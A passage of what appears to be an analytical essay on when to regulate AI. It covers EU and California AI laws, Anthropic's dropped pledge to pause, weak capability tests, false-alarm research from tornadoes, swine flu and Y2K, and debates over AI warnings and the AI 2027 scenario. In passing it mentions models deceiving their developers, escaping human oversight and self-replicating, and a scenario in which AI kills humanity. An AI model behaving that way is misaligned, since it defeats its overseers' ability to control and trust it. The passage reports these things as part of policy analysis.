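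The estimate came from a campaigner and supported the campaign's case for stricter rules. The percentages are small partly because the calculation uses the same annual wage bill for every developer, €41 million, based on OpenAI's. If a company built a model for €5 million and faced the same compliance bill, that bill would equal about a sixth of its investment. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay, legal uncertainty, and products that companies decide not to offer in Europe.

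A summary accompanying the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) forecast that businesses would save €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers a wider package of changes to digital law, including rules on reporting cyber incidents, so it doesn't measure the cost of regulating AI too soon.

### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 was closer to the kind of law that people with short timelines want. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill was therefore based on the assumptions that training cost was a fair guide to danger and that developers could judge catastrophic risk before release.

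Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Large technology companies and several members of Congress had campaigned against the bill, so his stated reasons may not fully explain the veto.

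Newsom then asked three prominent academics for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, published in June 2025. Much of the evidence it describes from the nine months after the veto supported his decision. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that gained a lot from reasoning at run time, and DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small company could build an influential model cheaply. A threshold based on the cost of training would have been a poor guide to either development.

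Other evidence favored the bill's supporters. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. There were also more signs that models could deceive their developers. Waiting therefore had option value, as its defenders would expect, because it revealed that the bill used a poor measure of the danger. But it also revealed that the danger was growing.

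Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that the government collect reports of harmful incidents. They pointed out, as a reason to act early, that leaving a technology alone can also produce lock-in. The designers of the internet made technical choices that persisted long after the security risks became clear.

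Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and to protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 53 allows a developer to release any model as long as it follows its own published plan and reports honestly.

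SB 53 still uses a training compute threshold, applying to models above 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against relying on company size, since a small company can build a risky model. But errors in coverage matter less when the law mostly requires documents. A company covered by mistake has to publish a plan it didn't need, while under SB 1047 it might have had to keep a harmless model off the market.

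The veto left California without any such law for a year, and with permanently weaker duties than SB 1047 would have imposed. Whether that was a good trade depends on what the stronger duties would have prevented. No catastrophe that SB 1047 was designed to stop occurred in that year, so the delay alone probably did little harm. The loss of the stronger duties matters more to someone who expects dangerous models within a few years.

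### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the best-known example of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure when a stated capability appears. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

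An if-then commitment is meant to solve the problem of preparing too early. Nobody has to agree on a date, and people can put off expensive measures until they need them. For this to work, people have to describe the dangerous capability in advance and have a test that shows when a model has it. Anthropic's commitment also required it to be willing to stop while its competitors carried on.

The first serious trial concerned weapons. Anthropic required Level 3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In February 2025 it said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with them because it could no longer rule out that the model had that capability, although its tests had not shown that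 it did.

This was a sensible way to handle a poor test, since a filter on questions about weapons does far less harm than a weapon would. The same standard would be much harder to apply to a pause. A company that stopped development whenever it could not rule out danger might have to stop for years, because better models make danger harder to rule out and the tests may not improve as quickly.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version based on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

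The company gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests could suggest that a model was near a threshold without showing whether the model had crossed it. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were beyond what one company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

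Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but feared that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another weakness of the new condition is that the promise no longer applies when a company's rivals are close behind, which is when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

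Both sides have a point about the value of the original promise. If competitors had carried on, a pause by Anthropic alone might have delayed dangerous AI very little, and the most cautious developer would have lost influence. But the promise was also supposed to show other companies and governments that such limits were possible, and it could do that only as long as Anthropic kept it. Because no outsider had to agree to changes, Anthropic could correct its policy easily, but the policy also offered little protection once it became hard to keep.

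### Which problems came from acting early

A simple way to tell whether a problem with a rule came from writing it too early is to ask whether the same rule, written several years later, would have had the same problem.

| Problem | Would writing the rule later have avoided it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's lower bound covered models already in use | Perhaps, with more evidence about those models | Weak evidence and a poor choice of number |
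| The EU's compute threshold went out of date | Only for a while | A fixed number in a fast-changing field |
| The EU left it in place until at least April 2026 | No | Slow administration and disagreement about the purpose |
| High-risk duties were due before the standards | Probably | Early deadlines and slow standards bodies |
| "Safety component" was badly defined | No | Poor drafting |
| SB 1047 measured danger by training cost | Partly | Early science |
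| Anthropic could not tell whether models had crossed its thresholds | Only if tests had improved | Early science |
| Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause | Probably not | Competition |

Some of these judgements could reasonably go the other way. Anthropic might have kept its pledge if clear test results had persuaded its competitors to stop too, in which case immature science would deserve more of the blame. Lobbying is also hard to classify, because companies are more likely to win exemptions when thin evidence leaves officials less able to answer them.

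Even so, the evidence supports only part of the critics' prediction. They were right that early rules would rely on poor measures. Every compute threshold in this history has had serious flaws. Everyone who discussed compute thresholds in comments on Bommasani and colleagues' draft acknowledged this, including those who wanted to keep them. Permanent lock-in has been less common so far. The EU amended its high-risk rules within eight months of the Commission's proposal, California replaced a rejected bill within a year, and Anthropic rewrote its policy when it wanted to.

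However, a few years is a short time to look for lock-in. The nuclear rules that Bryan and Teodoridis describe shaped the industry for decades, and a similar effect in AI might not be visible yet. Most of the corrections also made companies' duties later or lighter, as companies wanted. People who worry about preparing too late could fairly say that early AI rules have proved too easy to weaken.

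### Disclosure first

Casper and colleagues recommended starting with rules that produce evidence, and SB 53 broadly follows that approach. Bommasani and colleagues think such rules are cheap to comply with because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also argue that incident reporting can reveal dangers nobody thought to list in advance.

Disclosure laws can still be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a US scheme for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be much larger. People often fail to report even when the law requires it, as doctors and others do with bad reactions to vaccines. Companies may also decide that a law does not apply to them. When New York left employers to judge whether its rules on AI covered them, many did nothing. Outsiders need some way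 to check who should be disclosing, which is one reason legislators keep using compute to decide who is covered, despite its faults.

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety plans, so it would not stop a developer from removing a promise to pause, but it would require the developer to publish and explain the change. Disclosure helps only if someone with the power to respond is paying attention, and it does not address dangers that appear between reports.

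### Review dates

Regular reviews could keep a rule from going out of date. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold left unchanged will be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 after six months and 27 after three years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends, without testing the idea, that public bodies review their AI controls quarterly or every six months, looking at incidents, near misses and changes in how much the systems do on their own.

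The EU's experience suggests that allowing regulators to review a rule does not ensure that they will update it. The Commission could have changed its threshold at any time, and its own researchers had studied the question, but nothing forced it to decide. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. The legislature still has to adopt them, so California could also fail to decide.

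A stronger version would attach a consequence to missing the review. For example, the threshold could change automatically by a set formula unless officials chose another number. Legislators would have to decide in advance whether the threshold should rise with the most advanced models or fall as efficiency improves, a decision the EU has so far avoided. But automatic changes make rules less predictable for companies that plan years ahead, and frequent reviews give lobbyists more chances to weaken the rule.

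The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other tools, which resembles the sunrise clauses that Dickinson and Frazier favour. The final law instead uses fixed dates, which let companies plan and prevent slow committees from postponing the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between another postponement and enforcing duties that companies don't know how to meet.

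### If-then commitments and unreliable tests

Xavier also recommends if-then triggers that take effect automatically, such as stricter access controls or compulsory review when a certain capability or pattern of misuse appears. Their weakness is that they depend on reliable testing, and Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc".

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gathers evidence on tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with several steps. One study it cites found that the tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks did not properly measure what they were supposed to. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Another study compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the AI Act and found none about escaping human oversight, self-replication or developing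 AI autonomously. Companies and government institutes have private tests for some of these abilities, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but outsiders can't easily check those tests.

Caban adds that errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity because of badly chosen tasks, 20% because simulated users behave unlike real ones, and 25% because of unreliable scoring, it retains at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. He presents this as a rough guide, not a proven law, and the three losses are illustrative. Still, the calculation shows why a score may be a weak basis for a legal duty even when every stage of the test looks reasonable.

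The cost-loss rule shows that an unreliable test can be useful for deciding on some precautions and useless for others. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous capability and will cause a given loss unless the developer takes a precaution. A weak test detects 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it will flag 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 8 in 26 chance of being dangerous. A better test might detect 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

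| | Chance of danger after a positive result | Chance of danger after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 31% | 2.7% |
| Better test | 68% | 0.6% |

If a precaution costs 1% of the loss, the developer should take it whatever the weak test shows, because even a negative result leaves a 2.7% chance of danger. If it costs 50% of the loss, no result from the weak test can justify it. The weak test affects the decision only for precautions that cost between 2.7% and 31% of the loss, while the better test affects it for those that cost between 0.6% and 68%.

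This helps to explain what happened to Anthropic's policy. The company added safeguards against misuse because they were a small enough burden for an uncertain result to justify them. For a long pause, it would have wanted a much clearer result than its tests could give. Someone who thinks the loss could include human extinction would put the cost-loss ratio for a pause much lower, and might conclude that an uncertain result was enough. People who disagree about the size of the loss will therefore disagree about how good the test has to be. An if-then commitment that doesn't specify what happens after an unclear result postpones that argument until the result arrives, which is a bad time to have it.

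Timing limits these commitments as well. Developers can test a model only once they have trained it, so the results come too late to trigger measures that were needed during training. Google deals with this by setting an early-warning level below the dangerous one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it, Google said a version released in the next few months might reach the dangerous level. Anthropic had about three months between its warning in February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4, which was long enough to prepare filters and other safeguards but not to build a secure computing centre, train inspectors or negotiate a treaty. For measures that take years, the trigger would have to be a capability that appears years before the dangerous one, and nobody has shown that current tests can identify such a capability.

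## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Jack Clark feared that a dramatic warning about AI that proved false would make people take later ones less seriously. Katja Grace's defence of frequent false alarms works only if people keep responding to them. Meteorologists have had the same worry for decades, and they have data on it because they issue thousands of warnings and count how many turn out to be false.

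### Tornado warnings and deaths

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a national ratio of 74% over five years.

The share of tornado warnings that turn out to be false alarms differs from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used those differences to test whether false alarms affected casualties between 1986 and 2004. They found that where the share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a place and the average), a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. They allowed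 for how strong each tornado was, how common tornadoes were in the area and how much notice people had.

This is a large effect, and deaths are the outcome that matters most. But casualty records don't show how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may also have poorer radar coverage or storms that are harder to read, which would make even their correct warnings less useful.

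Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but then they miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that this happened in the United States, where forecasters raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful. Simmons told the newspaper that he still saw merit in cutting false alarms. However, a 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes reduce trust too, so forecasters can't protect their credibility simply by issuing fewer warnings.

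### What people do when they hear a warning

Trainor and colleagues examined whether people do less to protect themselves where more of the warnings have been false alarms. They interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county, covering 17 events between 2008 and 2010. They then compared what people said they had done to protect themselves with the county's false-alarm ratio over the previous three years.

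People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Trainor and colleagues estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of doing anything by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. The odds of acting are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting, so if half the people in a county would otherwise act, an 18% cut brings that down to 45%.

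In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur, and asked whether people had taken physical action after an alert, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted.

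A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small to detect one, but that isn't what happened here. The published estimates and their standard errors give these 95% ranges for a ten-point rise in the actual ratio:

| | Change in the odds of acting | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, first two surveys | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, last two surveys | +3% | −6% to +13% |

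The ranges hardly overlap, so the two studies disagree, although Trainor and colleagues' range is probably too narrow. Their 804 respondents came from the areas of only 17 events, and everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so anything else unusual about a few counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution". Lim and colleagues covered far more counties, but they relied on people's memories of storms that could have been years old. Their respondents also lived where nearly all warnings are false. The average county ratio was about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%. Going from 85% to 95% may make little difference to people already used to false alarms.

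Both surveys did find that people have little idea how often warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed 39% on average, less than half the true figure. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale of ten, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. People's impressions did not closely follow the actual ratio in either study.

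This makes the effect that Trainor and colleagues found harder to explain. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, the people who notice the most false alarms should respond least, but in their data the perceived frequency made no difference. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the odds of acting were actually 0.8% higher for each extra percentage point in the perceived false alarm ratio. The most likely reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Experience of false alarms could still change people's habits without their being able to report it, but neither study can show that.

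People's predictions of their own behavior are also a poor guide. After a false alarm, 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding, which can use up the few minutes a tornado warning gives. When asked why they had not acted in the past, 868 people said previous experience suggested they were safe, and 459 said they had not believed the alert. Lim and colleagues conclude that an undecided forecaster should issue the warning. That seems reasonable for one more tornado warning, but their data cannot show what would happen if forecasters issued many more.

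### Two hurricanes that missed

Evacuating for a hurricane is much more disruptive than spending a few minutes in the basement, so one might expect a false alarm to make people more likely to ignore later warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers question 271 residents at shops in two South Carolina resorts.

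*Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), a talk about the study, reports that 42% of respondents left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The first false alarm didn't stop people from leaving the second time, but Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. About three-quarters made the same choice both times. When interviewers asked about the next hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend, mostly on the storm's strength and path, and 21% said they would stay. Of those who would stay, 81% had stayed for both storms, and only a few mentioned false alarms.

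Officials did worse, with only 6–8% of residents naming the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concludes that false alarms played a minor role in decisions to evacuate but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. The second conclusion is weaker, because nobody had asked the same residents about the governor before Bertha. But the findings suggest that people can lose faith in whoever gives a warning and still take the danger seriously, as long as they can check it somewhere else, as these residents could by watching the storm's track on television.

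### Salting the roads in a laboratory

Unlike the researchers above, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled how many false alarms people experienced, in an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk ice. They saw a forecast of the overnight temperature and a computer program's advice on whether to salt.

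The experiment had 354 participants, according to *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, InsuranceNewsNet's copy of the press release. Some participants saw 29 false alarms among the program's 45 recommendations to salt (64%), and others saw 38 among 56 (68%). The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made decisions that earned them less. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, because reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions can be right, because adding false alarms did some harm but removing some brought no clear benefit.

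Telling people the probability of freezing improved both compliance and the quality of decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Someone told that the chance of ice is 30% knows why the program recommended salt and isn't surprised when the roads stay clear.

Judging by the weather studies, false alarms probably reduce responses somewhat, but one or two are unlikely to make people stop responding. The fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers give up after two or three alarms, seems exaggerated. The best evidence for an effect comes from the experiment, where the stakes were small, and from casualty records, which don't show how people responded to the warnings.

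### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American campaign against swine flu in 1976 is a closer comparison to preparing for transformative AI than sounding a siren is, because a government would prepare once, at great expense and in public. Joseph Califano, who became US health secretary the following year, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to work out what had gone wrong. They published their account as *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

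Early in 1976, flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One died, and a few hundred turned out to have caught a strain related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter and recommended vaccinating the whole population. Officials left out the uncertainty as they passed the news up through the government. David Mathews, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, told the White House budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year, although his advisers had told him, when he asked, that the probability of a pandemic was unknown. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States" and asked Congress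 for $135 million.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for making two decisions at once when only one was urgent. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so they had to start in the spring. But officials didn't have to decide in March whether to use it. They could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. They discussed this but rejected it because they feared flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. They never set out what evidence would change their minds, and when the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, they carried on. By committing to vaccination so early, they gave up the option value of waiting, discussed earlier, and gained very little.

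Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection in about ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among people who had recently had it. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Schonberger and colleagues later counted 1,098 cases of the syndrome nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in vaccinated people. They estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total. In a pandemic like that of 1918, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this harm, but no pandemic came.

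The vaccination program did damage beyond the vaccine's side effects. Sencer lost his job. Manufacturers had combined the swine flu vaccine for older people with one against the flu that was actually circulating, so the suspension also left older people without protection they needed until Califano allowed those vaccinations to resume in February 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed officials for giving too little thought to how the public would see their institutions in the long run.

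It is harder to say how much trust Americans lost, or for how long. Childhood vaccination rates rose in the late 1970s, helped by a national campaign and by states that enforced their school-entry rules, so parents evidently didn't turn against vaccines in general. Any loss of trust may have had more to do with the injuries than with the missing pandemic. The programme is therefore better evidence about harmful precautions than about false alarms alone. For AI, it suggests that warnings lose more credibility when they lead to harmful measures than when the measures merely turn out to be unnecessary.

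### The year 2000 problem

The swine flu campaign was clearly a false alarm, since most Americans never had the vaccine and still didn't catch it. People still disagree about whether the year 2000 problem ever posed much danger.

To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared that this would stop payments, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent years finding and fixing the faults. The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many organisations used the occasion to replace old equipment they would have replaced soon anyway.

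On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Those who had done the work said that it had succeeded, and sceptics said that the danger had been exaggerated. Both explanations predict a quiet New Year, so the quiet New Year could not settle the matter. Suppose that someone gave even odds in advance that the danger was real, and thought that the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a disaster if it was. When no disaster follows, the chance that the danger was real falls only to

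0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%.

If nobody had repaired anything, and a real danger would certainly have led to disaster, the same quiet New Year would have shown that the danger was not real. Better preparation therefore makes it harder to tell, when no disaster happens, whether the danger was real.

We can only tell whether preparation prevented harm or the alarm was false by looking at those who didn't prepare. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin notes that Italy and Russia started late and spent relatively little, yet had no more Y2K problems than the United States or Australia. He estimates that Australia spent about 12 billion Australian dollars. Many small firms also did little and had few problems. He concludes that much of the money was wasted, and that repairing most systems only when they failed would have been cheaper.

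In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate's special committee on the Y2K problem considered why countries that prepared little had few serious failures, and it thought the American effort was justified. Countries that spent little generally relied less on computers. They could also use corrected software that others had already paid for, and those that started late knew which faults were serious and which they could ignore. Their experience therefore doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

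Some year 2000 faults that people missed caused real errors. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Most plausibly, the main software needed correcting, but much of the checking of individual devices, and of systems that could safely fail for a day, was unnecessary. The comparison between countries supports a smaller programme better than it supports doing nothing.

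Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that the warning prevented the harm, and sometimes they are right. But the claim is believable only if the precautions could have prevented the harm and similar places that didn't take them did worse. For the most serious dangers from AI, there may be no such places, because a model that escaped human control in one country would threaten the others too. Smaller precautions are easier to judge. For example, if some companies filter dangerous questions about biology and others don't, investigators can compare how people misuse their models.

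### Warnings about something that has never happened

The effect sizes from weather research probably don't apply to AI. A county gets warnings every year, and the participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment received dozens of recommendations and soon found out whether each was right. Transformative AI has never arrived, so warnings about it have no false-alarm ratio, and it may take a decade to find out whether a warning was wrong. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while preparing for AI could take years of work and political effort, which might make people less patient with false alarms. Legislators who supported an unpopular law and then saw no disaster also have more to lose than a household that sheltered in its basement for 15 minutes.

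Stating probabilities is more likely to help in both cases, because it changes how much the audience should infer from a few years without transformative AI. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years is as likely to be right as a sceptic who gives it 1%. If the five years pass without it, the listener's credence that the forecaster was right should fall only from 50% to 45%, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9%.

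Real audiences are less careful than this. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people knew exactly how often each kind of warning would be wrong, yet offered too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. A forecaster who works hard to be accurate may therefore earn less trust than they deserve. A probability also helps only if people pass it on accurately. In 1976, government officials turned a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu into a prediction of a million deaths before most of the public had heard of the threat.

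Warning agencies may keep more trust after a false alarm if they are open about their reasons. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people take less early action over time against hazards with many false alarms, but that openness from warning agencies can limit the scepticism. Trainor and colleagues' interviews suggest why. When asked to define a false alarm, 41% of people described a justified warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, which a few of them called a lie. An agency that shows its evidence gives people a reason to see a false alarm as justified. For AI, that would mean publishing the reasons for a warning when it is made, along with the evidence that would lead the forecaster to withdraw it, because an explanation that appears only after the date has passed is much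 easier to dismiss as an excuse.

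## Whether warnings about AI have already cost credibility

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, suggested to fellow researchers that their warnings had been "too successful too soon". Many of the best-known AI scientists and company heads had signed statements warning about human extinction, and political leaders around the world had promised to examine the danger.

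Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI capable of threatening humanity's survival was most likely more than ten years away, but the public was hearing a much more urgent message. If he was right, he reasoned, AI would by 2028 have brought many of its promised benefits and some harm, but nothing near a catastrophe. The "2023 furore" would look a bit silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. But the danger would only then be growing acute, and anyone trying to get governments to act together would have to persuade people who remembered the earlier warnings.

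The work might need decades and a lot of early support, so he didn't conclude that the campaign was a mistake. But he wanted campaigners to say clearly that nobody knew the date and that it could well be more than a decade away. He also advised them to cooperate with people who worry about AI's present harms, since those people would probably look right in five years.

### Whether visible progress keeps people worried

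One reader replied that if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033. People would see that more was coming, so few would accuse anyone of having cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely.

Other readers were less hopeful. Impressive AI is also useful, and people who benefit from it every day without seeing a disaster may decide that the warnings only slowed down something good. The harm they do see might not help much either, because anger about lost jobs or misinformation could lead to limits on AI products while laboratories keep building more dangerous systems.

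Someone else said that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change have kept people concerned for decades, although the worst outcomes they warned of haven't happened. This was a casual impression, and it leaves out campaigns that faded. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own comparison was with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the depletion of natural resources that many people remember as a failed prophecy. Climate campaigners can also point to decades of rising temperatures, whereas no agreed measurement shows how close AI is to escaping human control.

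### A search for failed predictions

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Soon afterwards, the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse looked for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had turned out to be wrong.

She first checked several published accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited such a prediction. Then she asked people on Twitter to send her examples. Nobody sent one that met her standard, but she admits the search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw her request and her followers mostly shared her views.

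Some of the supposed false alarms about extinction were about other risks. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse. For other warnings, it is too early to judge. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

Another investor claim from the same conference, which Hastings-Woodhouse also examined, was that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. She found Victorian doctors who feared that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers who were angry about deaths from overhead wires, but no credible expert who thought either technology would destroy humanity. A few people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow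 the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, whereas there is no such agreement about advanced AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse's search is good evidence that critics were exaggerating, but not that the warnings were accurate. Most forecasts with a date pointed to 2027 or later, so they could not have been proved wrong by early 2025, and a warning without a date can't be proved wrong. She sees this problem in Eliezer Yudkowsky's position that AI could start improving itself and overpower humanity at almost any point. He has repeatedly refused to give a date, and she accepts that people are entitled to distrust a prediction of disaster that can be postponed forever. If AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most, she thinks it will be fair to say that her own side, the AI safety community, cried wolf.

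Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that The Future Society's proposed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which covered models already in wide use, was too low and made later warnings easier to dismiss. The protest group StopAI reportedly claimed that any model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, and demanded that companies delete them all. She couldn't verify this, but if it is true, she considers it the clearest case of crying wolf she found. She asks critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe. That is fair, but the public may do so anyway, because exaggerated claims spread easily. A researcher who commented on her article complained that a popular social media account had made his team's laboratory experiment sound like an AI trying to escape in the real world.

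### Predictions and calls for precaution

Hastings-Woodhouse's main defence is that asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz has mocked people who confuse the two, comparing them to a villager who objects to posting a lookout because no wolves are in sight.

Under the cost-loss rule, if a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, a person who recommends it has to believe only that the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. When nothing happens, that belief has barely been tested. If the precaution costs half the loss, the person has to believe that disaster is more likely than not, and a few years without one count heavily against them.

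The distinction is a much better defense for people who ask for cheap measures, such as incident reports, than for people who ask for drastic ones. Deleting every model above 10^23 FLOP would have been extremely expensive. Only someone who thought the danger quite likely, or the loss almost unlimited, could reasonably have demanded it, so listeners had some reason to hear the demand as a prediction.

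### How people read AI 2027

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument was about what happens when people remember a date. The best-known date so far comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has AI far more capable than people. The scenario has one ending in which development slows down and another in which the race continues and AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030.

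AI 2027 presented its story as one of many possible futures, and compared the task of writing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The year in the title was the most likely single year for AGI in its forecast, not the median, which is the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. Forecasts for AGI usually have a long tail of later dates, so the most likely year can come well before the median, as it did in the Kokotajlo forecast that Toby Ord described.

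Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. According to the Romanian news report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from Antena 3, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it a work of fiction.

The forecasts then moved later, and then earlier again. The table gives the two lead forecasters' median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts made up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures were calculated by subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project reported that month.

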